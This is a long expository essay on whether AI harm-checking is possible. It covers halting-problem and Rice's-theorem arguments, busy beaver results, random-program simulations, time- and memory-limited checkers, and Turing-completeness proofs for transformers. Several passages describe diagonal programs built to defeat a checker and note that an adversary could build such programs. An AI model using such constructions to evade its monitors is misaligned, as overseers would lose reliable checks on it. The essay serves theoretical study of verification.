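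The collaborators then ran each machine through a series of programs called deciders. A decider may return UNKNOWN, but a result of HALT or NONHALT is always correct. Halting machines were easy to identify because they all stop within 47,176,870 steps, few enough for a modern computer to simulate.

To show that a machine runs forever, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. The set must include the starting configuration and exclude any in which the machine halts, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. The machine then never leaves the set, so it never halts. For example, suppose a machine starts in state A on a blank tape, which contains only 0s, and whenever it reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0 unchanged, moves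 right and stays in state A. The set of all configurations with state A and a blank tape proves that this machine never halts.

Every decider failed on thirteen machines, so contributors had to prove individually that each of them runs forever. One of the thirteen, Skelet #1, begins to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The whole argument, including the search through all 181 million machines, runs inside Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

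The proof removes the example that Alfonseca and colleagues used, but their more general point still holds. They had already conceded that undecidability doesn't prevent people from settling the question for a given n, and only means that the methods must become more and more complex as n grows.

Their comparison with superintelligence is weaker for a different reason. To show that one machine is the five-state busy beaver, mathematicians have to work out what every other five-state machine does, including the hardest ones. Experts who want to know whether a boxed AI is harmful need to examine only that AI. A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. A program of a million print instructions is much longer than GOLDBACH, yet anyone can predict what it will do.

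### Six states, and machines that set theory cannot settle

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to examine. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper, deciders and about 2,000 individual proofs had settled all but about 1,214 of them. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers of 2 whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, so nobody could discover that the machine halts by running it.

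Antihydra, one of the unsettled machines, starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces the current number x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as randomly as heads and tails, this becomes less likely as the sequence goes on. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and the same researchers expect a proof to be very hard to find because the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about a similar sequence.

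Antihydra is a program whose behaviour people can predict with great confidence but can't prove. That confidence depends on treating the sequence as random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a halting probability of 1 to a machine that provably runs forever. Other six-state machines are harder to predict. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that one of them has a 3/5 chance of running forever. That machine is unpredictable in the ordinary sense, at least for now, although its instruction table has only twelve entries.

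Mathematicians may eventually find a proof for each of these machines. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), are not enough to settle whether the machine halts. One such machine lists every proof that uses only these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it will run forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. It also cannot prove that the machine halts, as long as ZFC proves no falsehoods about halting.

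Programmers have built such a machine with 748 states. Blanchard and colleagues report later versions with 636 states and, pending verification, 432. They discuss these machines in terms of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the results also hold for ZFC because both theories prove the same facts about which machines halt. The minimum number of states could be much lower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot determine the value of S(20).

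If ZFC cannot settle whether a machine halts, the machine must run forever, because if it halted, a list of its steps would prove that it did. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, so they would expect the 748-state machine to run forever. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to the axioms makes it possible to prove this in a few lines, but the enlarged set of axioms cannot settle whether some other machine halts. As with checkers, every consistent theory of this kind leaves some program unsettled, though another such theory can settle that program.

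### How soon do random programs break a rule?

The hard machines are a tiny minority even among very small ones. The 1,214 unsettled six-state machines are about one in 27 million of those examined. Pérez-Acle ran simulations to find out how often a much cruder method fails on random programs. That method runs a program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if nothing forbidden has happened.

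His programs ran on a simple simulated computer whose instructions included adding one to a number, jumping to another line, publishing a value and performing the forbidden operation. He generated 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and this share varied little with length.

Most of the unsafe programs broke the rule within a few steps, with the median first violation between step 2 and step 6 at every program length. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed at most 2.9% at any program length, and a 32-step test at most 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs can delay a violation for longer, so Pérez-Acle concludes that no fixed test length is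 safe for programs of every size, although random programs seldom have such long delays.

He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two registers (storage cells for numbers) and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program performed the forbidden operation by step 6, so an 8-step test made no mistakes. Methods that gave a verdict only when they could prove a program safe or unsafe settled 98.2% of the programs and were never wrong.

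Longer tests did not help as much with secrecy, the rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. The test compared what a program had published for each secret by the time the test ended. Among the random programs, every test of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share did not fall as the tests got longer.

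Pérez-Acle traced these errors to differences in speed. Each wrongly rejected program he examined, in tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps, published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but faster for one than for the other. Suppose a program publishes a 0 every two steps for one secret and every three steps for the other. Both outputs are an endless row of 0s, but if the test stops at any point after the first few steps, the first row is longer. The test made no errors when both runs halted before it ended.

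These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify. This may make the safety test look better than it is, because a random program that first broke the rule after an enormous number of steps would be among the hardest to classify. He adds that he drew his programs uniformly from all sequences of instructions, and that a different distribution would give different rates. He also says the results do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave or how common deliberately deceptive programs are.

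### "Almost all programs" depends on the language

Simulations can only sample short programs, but mathematicians have also studied what happens to the share of hard cases as programs grow without limit. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first published in a journal in 2006) gives the best-known positive result. For one common type of Turing machine, it describes a fast method for deciding whether a program halts, which works on a share of n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

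Their machines have a tape with a left end, and a run stops if the head moves off that end. In a machine with a huge number of states, each of the first few steps almost certainly leads to a new state, whose instruction doesn't depend on the run so far. Across all possible programs, half of these instructions move the head left and half move it right, so the head moves as if by coin toss. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk, starting at the left end, will eventually step off it with probability 1.

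The typical program therefore falls off the tape before it has halted or repeated a state. The checker runs an n-state program for at most n steps to see whether this happens. The result is correct, but we learn very little from it about programs that do anything interesting. Almost all programs halt if falling off the tape counts as halting, and almost none do otherwise.

Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that the proof fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions, because the head cannot fall off the end of the tape. For those machines, they could show only that an easy check settles the roughly 13.5% of programs that have no instruction leading to the halt state. It was still unknown whether some checker could settle almost all programs for such machines when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) surveyed the subject in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal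 machines revisited*.

Valmari describes results like this one as an "anomaly stealing the result". To show how easily such anomalies arise, he invents SpaciousC++, a language in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its characters are spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Any C++ program can be written in SpaciousC++ by adding enough spaces at the front. But nearly all long SpaciousC++ programs halt immediately, so a checker that counts spaces is right about nearly all of them. Ordinary C++ has a similar anomaly. Nearly all long strings of characters fail to compile, so if these strings count as programs, nearly all programs are trivial.

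Other languages give the opposite result. In *On approximating real-world Halting Problems* (2005), Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler studied BF, a minimal programming language with only eight commands. For every BF program, longer versions that do exactly the same thing make up at least a fixed share of all programs at every sufficiently large size. In Valmari's version of the argument, any halting checker fails on its own diagonal program and on every longer version of it, so its failure rate can't shrink to zero as programs grow.

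Köhler and colleagues proved a stronger result about checkers that always answer but are sometimes wrong. For languages like BF, under a technical condition on how programs and inputs are combined, there is a fixed error rate above zero that every such checker reaches or exceeds at infinitely many program sizes. They also showed that, for any target above zero, some checker has an error rate at or below the target at infinitely many sizes. If the target is lower than the fixed rate, that checker's error rate must keep rising and falling as program size grows.

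Alfonseca and colleagues cite this paper when they say that, in the best case, people would have to live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but these results don't quite imply that. If program size is limited, an error-free checker exists, though nobody may know how to write it. If program size is unlimited, then in languages like BF no checker can keep its error rate arbitrarily small at all large sizes.

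However, the guaranteed share of hard cases may be extremely low. Valmari proved a similar result for C++ programs without comments, running on a computer with unlimited memory. For checkers that may abstain, his proof guarantees that the share reaches at least 1/(2 × 256^(p+1)) at infinitely many sizes, where p is the length in bytes of a program used in the proof. If that program were 1,000 bytes long, the guaranteed share would be about 1 in 10^2411. The real share could be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to expect anyone to come across a hard case by chance.

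Bienvenu and colleagues avoid some of these anomalies by considering only languages that are about as concise as possible, meaning that switching to another language can never shorten the program for a given output by more than a fixed amount. The share of hard cases does not vanish in these languages either. They also proved that, in these languages, the share of programs up to a given length that halt does not settle towards any value as the length increases.

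### From random programs to AI systems

All these results, whether simulated or proved, give every program of a given size equal weight, but AI systems are nothing like a random sample of programs. Developers write and train them for a purpose and discard the versions that don't work. The programs they keep are a tiny fraction of all programs of the same length. A theorem about 99.99% of programs could be true even if every AI system belonged to the remaining 0.01%. To show how little "almost every" can mean, Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that most possible C++ programs contain errors that stop them compiling, which isn't true of the software people actually run.

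The encouraging results therefore offer little reassurance about AI systems. Random programs are easy to predict mostly because they do so little. They fall off the tape, or they reach the forbidden operation within a few steps or not at all. A useful AI system must perform long computations that depend on its input, and selecting programs for usefulness removes most of the trivial ones. A harmful action triggered by an unusual input could also occur long after a 128-step test ends.

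The discouraging results are equally weak grounds for alarm. The hard cases in the proofs of Köhler and colleagues and of Valmari come from programs built around the checker they defeat. An engineer is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but an adversary might do so deliberately. Engineers also have good reasons to prefer code that they and their colleagues can understand, which random sampling does not favour. To find out how often AI systems are hard to predict, researchers would need to study actual AI systems and the specific questions people want answered about them.

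## What changes when running time and memory are limited?

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern programs that may use unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. On a machine with a fixed amount of memory, every yes-or-no question about what a program will do is decidable, but the method that proves this is too slow to use on all but the smallest machines. A diagonal argument with a time limit also shows that no always-correct checker can be fast on every program.

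### Every finite machine halts or repeats itself

Suppose a deterministic machine, one whose current state determines its next state, has m bits of memory and receives no input after it starts. These bits include everything that affects what the machine does next, such as its position in the program, so the machine has 2^m possible states.

Suppose a machine with only 2^m possible states has not halted after 2^m steps. It has then passed through 2^m + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it has been in at least one state twice. The same state always leads to the same next state, so the machine will repeat the steps between those two visits forever. Any such machine that halts therefore does so within 2^m steps.

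This gives an always-correct checker. It runs the machine for 2^m steps, and if the machine has performed no forbidden operation by then, it never will. The checker can also answer questions about the endless future, such as whether the machine will publish a value infinitely often, by running it for another 2^m steps. A machine that has not halted after the first 2^m steps is inside its loop, and the next 2^m steps take it round the whole loop at least once.

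If the machine receives input as it runs, its next state also depends on that input. The checker can draw a map with a point for every state and an arrow for every input the machine might receive there. Some sequence of inputs leads to the forbidden operation if and only if a path of arrows from the starting state does. Because the map is finite, an algorithm can search all of it.

Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 deterministic models with three states. He found that 1,850 of them never perform the forbidden operation, 1,452 keep the secret and 392 answer every request. He also tried a cruder check that approved a model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never approved an unsafe model, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Exact classification avoids this loss, but it has to take every state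 into account.

### Ten bits and three hundred bits

With m = 10 there are 1,024 states, and a person could trace them all by hand in an afternoon. With m = 300, enough memory to store about 37 characters of text, there are about 2 × 10^90 states. A computer that simulated 10^18 steps per second would need around 5 × 10^54 times the age of the universe to run through them. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 39 billion digits.

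A long run can still be easy to predict. Suppose a machine does nothing except count upwards from zero in a 300-bit register, and performs the forbidden operation when the register is full. Filling the register takes about 2^300 steps, too many for anyone to observe, but anyone who reads the machine's instructions knows that it would eventually perform the operation. So 2^m steps are needed only for the crudest method, which is to simulate the machine step by step.

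Limited memory can also change the answer to a question. GOLDBACH, the program that looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, but this assumes that it can store arbitrarily large numbers. Real hardware normally uses fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number occupies a fixed number of bits. Suppose GOLDBACH keeps its current number in 64 bits and ignores overflow. After 2^64 − 2 it should move on to 2^64, which does not fit, so the computer stores 0 instead. Zero is not the sum of two primes, so the program performs the forbidden operation.

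At a billion even numbers per second, this happens after about 290 years, or sooner if the conjecture has a small enough counterexample. The 64-bit program is therefore unsafe, and we can know this without running it or settling the conjecture.

### Why a deadline does not make checking fast

In practice, people often limit running time rather than memory. Operators set timeouts, and the blockchain platform Ethereum caps the computation that each transaction may use. With a time limit, the question becomes whether a program will perform the forbidden operation within its first T steps. A checker can always find out by running the program for T steps. For many programs, a checker could answer much sooner by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proved that no always-correct checker can answer much sooner for every program.

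His proof gives the diagonal program a deadline:

```
CHECK(p, T):
    # assumed to be always correct and always to finish
    # returns SAFE if p performs no forbidden operation
    # in its first T steps, otherwise UNSAFE

CONTRARY_T:
    run CHECK on (the text of CONTRARY_T, T)
    if CHECK returns SAFE: perform the forbidden operation
    else:                  halt
```

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, allows a program to obtain its own text. Let T be a million, and suppose CHECK needs only a thousand steps to produce its answer for CONTRARY_T. CONTRARY_T then has enough time to get that answer and do the opposite before the deadline, so CHECK's answer is wrong.

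So far this is the usual argument, but here CHECK can avoid the contradiction by being slow. If CONTRARY_T reaches the deadline of one million steps while still waiting for CHECK, it has done nothing forbidden by then, so SAFE is the right answer.

Let t be the number of steps CHECK takes and ℓ the length of the question. If CONTRARY_T spends c steps on each step of CHECK that it runs, it has the verdict within about c(t + ℓ) steps and needs only a few more to act on it. CHECK is wrong unless this total reaches T, so t must be at least roughly T/c. The constant c depends on the checker and the computer. A checker could therefore be several times faster than running the program, but this speedup cannot keep growing as the deadline gets longer.

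CONTRARY_T is also short, because it contains the deadline only as a number, and a billion takes 30 binary digits to write. Doubling the deadline adds one digit to the program's text and roughly doubles the minimum time that CHECK must spend on it. The minimum checking time therefore grows exponentially with the length of CHECK's input.

It might help if every program came with a short proof of the correct verdict that a checker could verify quickly. Pérez-Acle observes that if both SAFE and UNSAFE verdicts always had such proofs, every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. It is not known whether they all belong to NP.

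### Eight checkers against their own diagonal programs

Pérez-Acle then built the diagonal program for each of eight checkers, repeatedly doubling the deadline T from 8 steps to 1,024. One checker ran the program for all T steps, another for T/2 and a third for √T. Of the other five, one searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, one approved everything, one refused everything, one flipped a coin, and one judged programs by their length.

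The checker that used the whole budget took T + 1 steps and was right about its own diagonal program at all eight deadlines. It was also right about 40 ordinary cases not designed to defeat it. Each of the other seven checkers was wrong about its own diagonal program at every deadline. For example, the T/2 checker gave its answer after T/2 + 1 steps, and its diagonal program performed the forbidden operation two steps later.

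Even the coin-flipping checker never answered correctly, presumably because the experiments used fixed random seeds, so the diagonal program could reproduce the flip. A truly random coin would have been right about half the time. The proof guarantees that fast deterministic checkers fail once the deadline is long enough, so the test mainly shows that the construction works with programs only a few hundred characters long.

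A verdict of SAFE for T steps is useful only if something stops the program at step T. The successful checker correctly reports that its diagonal program does nothing forbidden within T steps. But if nobody stops that program, it receives the verdict just after step T and then performs the forbidden operation.

### The checker needs more memory than the programs

A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose a checker has no deadline and is always correct about programs that use at most m bits of memory. Its diagonal program needs as much memory as the checker, plus a small fixed amount, c bits, that depends on the length of the checker's code. If that total were m bits or less, the checker would have to judge the diagonal program and would get it wrong. The checker must therefore use more than m − c bits.

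The crude method from the start of this section uses about twice this minimum. It needs m bits to hold a copy of the machine and roughly another m to count steps up to 2^m. So a laptop cannot run an always-correct checker for every program that could fill its memory, but a computer with a little over twice the memory could if its running time were unlimited.

Nobody has proved that checking a 300-bit machine must sometimes take about 2^300 steps, and combining the two results does not prove it. The diagonal program for the deadline T = 2^300 runs the checker inside itself and may need far more than 300 bits to do so, in which case it is not a 300-bit machine. Whether some method could check all memory-limited programs quickly depends on an open problem, whether P equals PSPACE. If they are equal, every problem that an algorithm can solve in a reasonable amount of memory can also be solved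 in a reasonable amount of time. Most complexity theorists expect that they are not equal.

The proof has no such gap for time limits. In the worst case, an always-correct checker does about as much work as a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the program until the deadline and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle concludes that a checker that is faster than the sandbox on every program must abstain or make mistakes on some of them. His theorem does not cover average speed, and most of his random programs were easy to judge after a few steps.

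Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that a harm checker would have to simulate the AI. That is still not true in general, but Pérez-Acle's theorem supports the weaker claim that a checker that must be right about every program will sometimes have to do about as much computation as simulating the program would take, whatever method it uses.

### Is running a copy first a prediction?

A predictor only has to forecast an agent's choice before the agent makes it, so running a copy of the agent's program in advance counts as prediction, even though it is also a way of watching what the program does. If a deterministic program is due to run on Tuesday, somebody can run a copy on Monday from the same starting state and with the same input. Barring hardware faults, the original will produce the same result.

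Weather forecasters do something similar. They have no formula for Friday's rain, so they simulate the atmosphere in small time steps. The result is uncertain because they don't know the exact state of the atmosphere, but it is still a forecast. It is useful because the computer finishes simulating Friday's weather before Friday.

The copy also has to finish before the original. It can start earlier or run on a faster machine, but sometimes neither is possible. A trading program that responds to a new price within a millisecond leaves no time for a trial run with that price.

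Unknown input is usually the bigger obstacle. A trial run predicts what the program will do with one input. A developer can't yet test a chatbot on a message that somebody will write next month, and can't test it on every possible message either, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 5 × 10^147 messages of 100 characters. To cover all of them, the developer needs an argument about the program, such as a proof that it contains no instruction that can send money.

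Anything that can differ between the two runs counts as input, including the clock, random numbers and replies from other computers. A program that reads the date may behave well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so a copy run on Monday to predict Tuesday's behaviour has to be given Tuesday's date. An agent that is told the prediction before it acts also has an input that the copy lacked, which creates a separate problem.

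### Is capable AI computationally irreducible?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome substantially faster than by carrying out its steps. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They argue that an AI with general intelligence must be expressive enough for the theorems of Gödel and Turing to apply to it, and that sufficiently powerful models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". They conclude that perfect alignment with human values is unattainable, and they propose relying on a mixed population of competing AI agents instead.

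In their 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues explain how expressiveness can lead to unpredictability. By Gödel's theorem, any sufficiently rich formal framework leaves some true statements unproved. An AI working within such a framework will meet some of these statements and have to use heuristics or outside data to decide what to do, "which may lead to unpredictable outcomes". Any system of constraints on the AI is also incomplete, so they infer that no finite series of controls can guarantee full predictability.

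An AI that cannot prove a statement may still be easy to predict. Suppose a program spends up to an hour searching for a proof and returns DON'T KNOW if it finds none. If we give it a statement that its axioms cannot settle, we can predict that it will return DON'T KNOW. Heuristics are programs too, so a copy of the AI can run them. A forecaster may well fail to anticipate the data an AI receives from outside, but the same is true of a thermostat, and this has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

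Universality doesn't show that a system's behaviour is unpredictable either. A universal system can run irreducible computations, but it can also run a simple counter, which is easy to predict. SAFE_RUN, the interpreter that skips every harmful call, is universal, yet we can be certain that it will never make one.

In their preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast general intelligence with systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which they call predictable. Questions in Presburger arithmetic are decidable, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for answering them needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some questions of length n, where c is a fixed number above zero. Decidability is therefore a poor guide to what people can predict in practice, since some decidable questions take too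 long to answer and some questions about universal systems are easy.

The preprint also defines irreducible behaviour differently from Wolfram, as behaviour that people cannot reduce to understandable principles in order to control it. The two definitions are not equivalent. For example, CONTRARY_T is a few lines long and easy to understand, but the checker inside it cannot analyse it quickly.

If some future AI is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, nobody could learn its exact output much sooner than by doing the computation. People could still forecast that output by running a copy of the AI first. Irreducibility makes a forecast impossible only when they need the exact output and no copy can finish in time.

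Less exact forecasts may not require running the computation. For example, a program might carry out a trillion steps of an irreducible process and print the final digit. We can't tell which digit it will print without carrying out those steps, but we can tell from the code that it will print a single digit and will not send an email.

The experiments in the 2026 paper found regularities of this kind. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics in two set-ups. One used proprietary models and a human provocateur, and the other used open models, some instructed to be subversive. The proprietary models moved towards a positive tone whatever the human did, while the open models changed their positions more often and expressed a wider range of views. Ten topics is a small sample, and an automatic sentiment score is a rough measure of tone. Someone who knew these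 results could still reasonably guess the tone of another such debate, even if they couldn't predict any of its sentences.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that model behaviour is inherently unpredictable "due to its equivalence to the Halting Problem". But every debate they ran was certain to end, because they stopped each one after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes, whichever came first.

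Their proposed remedy also depends on predicting systems that they regard as unpredictable. In the preprint, they argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, provided that the agents are independent and have unrelated goals. This forecast may be good if the agents really are independent, but universality is no reason to think that they would be.

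### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the finite world

If unlimited running time is the problem, one response is to build AI only from machines that are sure to halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) takes this approach. Pérez-Acle describes the paper as a study of restricted architectures that take inputs of a fixed length and can be evaluated exactly. The fixed length matters because questions about infinitely many inputs can be undecidable even when every machine is sure to halt.

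One objection to this line of thought is based on a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as a set of computers and the cables that connect them. A sentence of first-order logic can express a claim about such a structure, such as that every computer has a cable to some other computer. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

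The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Given a machine T and an input w, one writes a sentence that describes a complete record of T running on w. The first row of the record is the starting position, each later row follows from the one before by T's rules, and in the last row T has halted. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if T halts on w, because otherwise no complete record is finite. An algorithm that could tell whether the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

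If each structure represents a possible configuration of hardware and surroundings, and the sentence expresses that the AI is safe, then certifying safety in every possible configuration is undecidable in general, even though each configuration is finite. A search can find a configuration in which the AI is unsafe if one exists, but no general procedure can confirm that none exists.

The mathematics is right, but "all finite configurations" is an infinite class, because the theorem sets no upper limit on their size. Exhaustive search still settles the question for any single configuration, and for all configurations up to a given size, since there are only finitely many of those.

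Suppose a version of GOLDBACH stores its numbers in b bits and halts when the next number would not fit. For any particular b, an algorithm can determine whether this version ever performs the forbidden operation by running it until it halts. But the claim that it is safe for every b is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture.

A company that wants to know whether its AI is safe on the computers it owns needs an answer for only one value of b, or a few. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters to someone who wants a single certificate that stays valid on machines of any size. The theorem rules out only a general method for issuing such certificates, and particular ones can be easy to find. For example, a program is safe for every b if its text contains no forbidden operation and no way of creating one.

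The objection is stronger when it concerns feasibility rather than decidability. If the given structure is the full map of a computer's states, an exhaustive search may have to check up to 2^m states, where m is the number of bits of memory. With m = 300, there can be too many states to check one by one, so a practical analysis needs an argument that avoids doing so.

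## Do the theorems apply to neural networks and language-model agents?

A neural network is a program, although training rather than a programmer sets most of the numbers that determine what it does. The halting theorem and Rice's theorem may limit what people can know about a network, depending on whether they ask what it does on one given input, on every input up to a set length, or on every input of any length. These questions differ greatly for language models, the networks behind chatbots.

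### One prompt, every prompt of 1,000 tokens, every prompt

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, a model makes a forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, and the last one gives every possible token a score. The amount of arithmetic depends only on the size of the network and the length of the text. No layer contains a loop that could run forever, so a forward pass always halts.

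A short ordinary program turns these passes into a reply. It picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and starts another pass, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a maximum length. A 500-token reply therefore takes about 500 forward passes. Anyone with a copy of the model can find out how it will respond to a given prompt by running it.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10^5000 possible prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Because this number is finite, every yes-or-no question about what the model does with these prompts is decidable. But testing can't cover them all. Even if there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had tested a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^107.

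If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many, and questions about all of them can be undecidable even though the network halts on each one. The same was true of the always-halting programs that might return DEFECT on some input. However, deployed models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can process at once. If a model refuses prompts longer than this limit, a question about every prompt it accepts covers only a finite set.

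### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Rice's theorem concerns programs in a universal language. Several proofs show that neural networks can simulate any Turing machine, but each proof assumes that some resource can grow without limit. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) identifies which resource grows in each proof.

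In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag gave an early proof that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. These networks read their input one symbol at a time and carry forward a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. The proof stores the Turing machine's tape in the digits of these numbers. In a simplified version, the tape 0110 becomes the number 0.0110. To put a 1 in front, the network divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.10110. Every extra symbol on the tape needs another digit, so the numbers must have unlimited precision.

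A recurrent network that uses fixed-width arithmetic has a finite number of states, so the halting theorem does not apply to it. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a network whose hidden state contains D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) hidden states. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with no memory beyond its current state. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, there are up to 2^16,000 states, which is still too many to search.

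Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer uses an operation called attention, which scores the positions in the text and takes a weighted average of the information they hold. Deployed models use softmax, a smooth function that gives every position some weight. Many proofs instead use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the positions with the highest score.

Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Their transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer then works out which square the head is on and looks back for the last symbol written there. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted the method in 2024 to decoder-only transformers, the type that most chatbots use.

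As the text gets longer, the network needs more precision to distinguish positions. Some constructions mark position i with the number 1/i. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1/1000 and 1/1001 round to the same number, so a network that relied on this difference would be unable to distinguish the two positions.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem with a transformer whose window holds only the last s tokens. Each new token pushes out the oldest, so the window works like a queue. A Post machine, another universal kind of computer, needs only a queue for memory. The precision and the number of parameters stay fixed, but simulating a machine with more memory takes a longer window, and the way the network marks positions also changes with the window's length.

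Li and Wang also proved a converse. With a window proportional to s, transformers of this kind can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. A model with a fixed window therefore has bounded memory. If it always picks the top-scoring token, it must eventually stop or begin to repeat itself, like any machine with finitely many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, this happens within about 10^5000 tokens.

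All these transformer proofs use hardmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses softmax instead, and its proof has the transformer simulate a counter machine, whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. The paper's definitions have to allow replies that never end. Brösamle and Eckstein note that simulating a Turing machine this way can take exponentially more steps than the Turing machine itself takes.

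Brösamle and Eckstein's proof comes closest to deployed models because it uses softmax attention and rounded numbers. For any Turing machine and any limit on its running time, they construct a transformer that simulates the machine up to that limit. The number of layers and the width of each layer grow only with the logarithm of the limit, and Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. A network of practical size could therefore carry out very long computations, but no single network in this construction can simulate a machine for an unlimited time.

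| Proof | What must grow to simulate longer or larger computations |
|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | bits per number, in proportion to the machine's memory |
| Pérez and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal | length of the text, in proportion to the number of steps; bits per number, with its logarithm |
| Li and Wang | context window, in proportion to the machine's memory; number of tokens written |
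| Jiang and colleagues | length of the text, up to exponentially in the number of steps; bits per number |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | length of the text, in proportion to the number of steps; layers and their width, with the logarithm of the limit |

In these proofs, mathematicians choose the network's weights, so the results show what some transformer could do, not what training produces. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer exists that can compute any computable function described in its prompt. This idealised network would resemble HaltHarm, the program in the containment argument, because no checker could correctly predict what it does with every prompt, even though its weights never change. The paper acknowledges that practical transformers have bounded context windows, and that the existence of such a network does not mean that training would find it.

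### A "language model" built around a Turing machine

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), an essay on the newsletter platform Substack, uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a language model will never advocate violence. It supposes that an oracle can tell, for any language model and prompt, whether the model will ever print a sentence that does so. Given a Turing machine T and an input x, it then describes this model:

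```
MODEL_TX():
    repeat:
        run T on x for one more step
        if T has halted: print a sentence advocating violence, and stop
        else:            print a harmless sentence about T's state
```

MODEL_TX advocates violence if and only if T halts on x. This is the reduction from the containment argument, with a violent sentence in place of HarmHumans(), and it shows that the oracle cannot exist.

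The essay says that building MODEL_TX out of a real language model would be difficult, so it uses "a fairly trivial “LLM”" instead, which is just an arbitrary program that prints sentences. The argument therefore proves that no oracle works for every program of that kind, which already follows from Rice's theorem. A trained transformer whose replies stop after 10,000 tokens is not such a program. For a given prompt, we can find out whether its reply advocates violence by running it and reading the reply.

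The guarantee that the essay calls impossible is also possible for some systems. A chatbot that chooses each reply from a list of 200 harmless sentences will never advocate violence, however complicated the network that chooses them, though it can say very little. A guarantee is much harder to obtain for a chatbot that writes freely, because of the number of possible prompts and the difficulty of defining "advocates violence", neither of which appears in the reduction.

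The essay itself calls the demand for an AI that never misbehaves a "straw man", and it supports research on making misbehaviour less likely.

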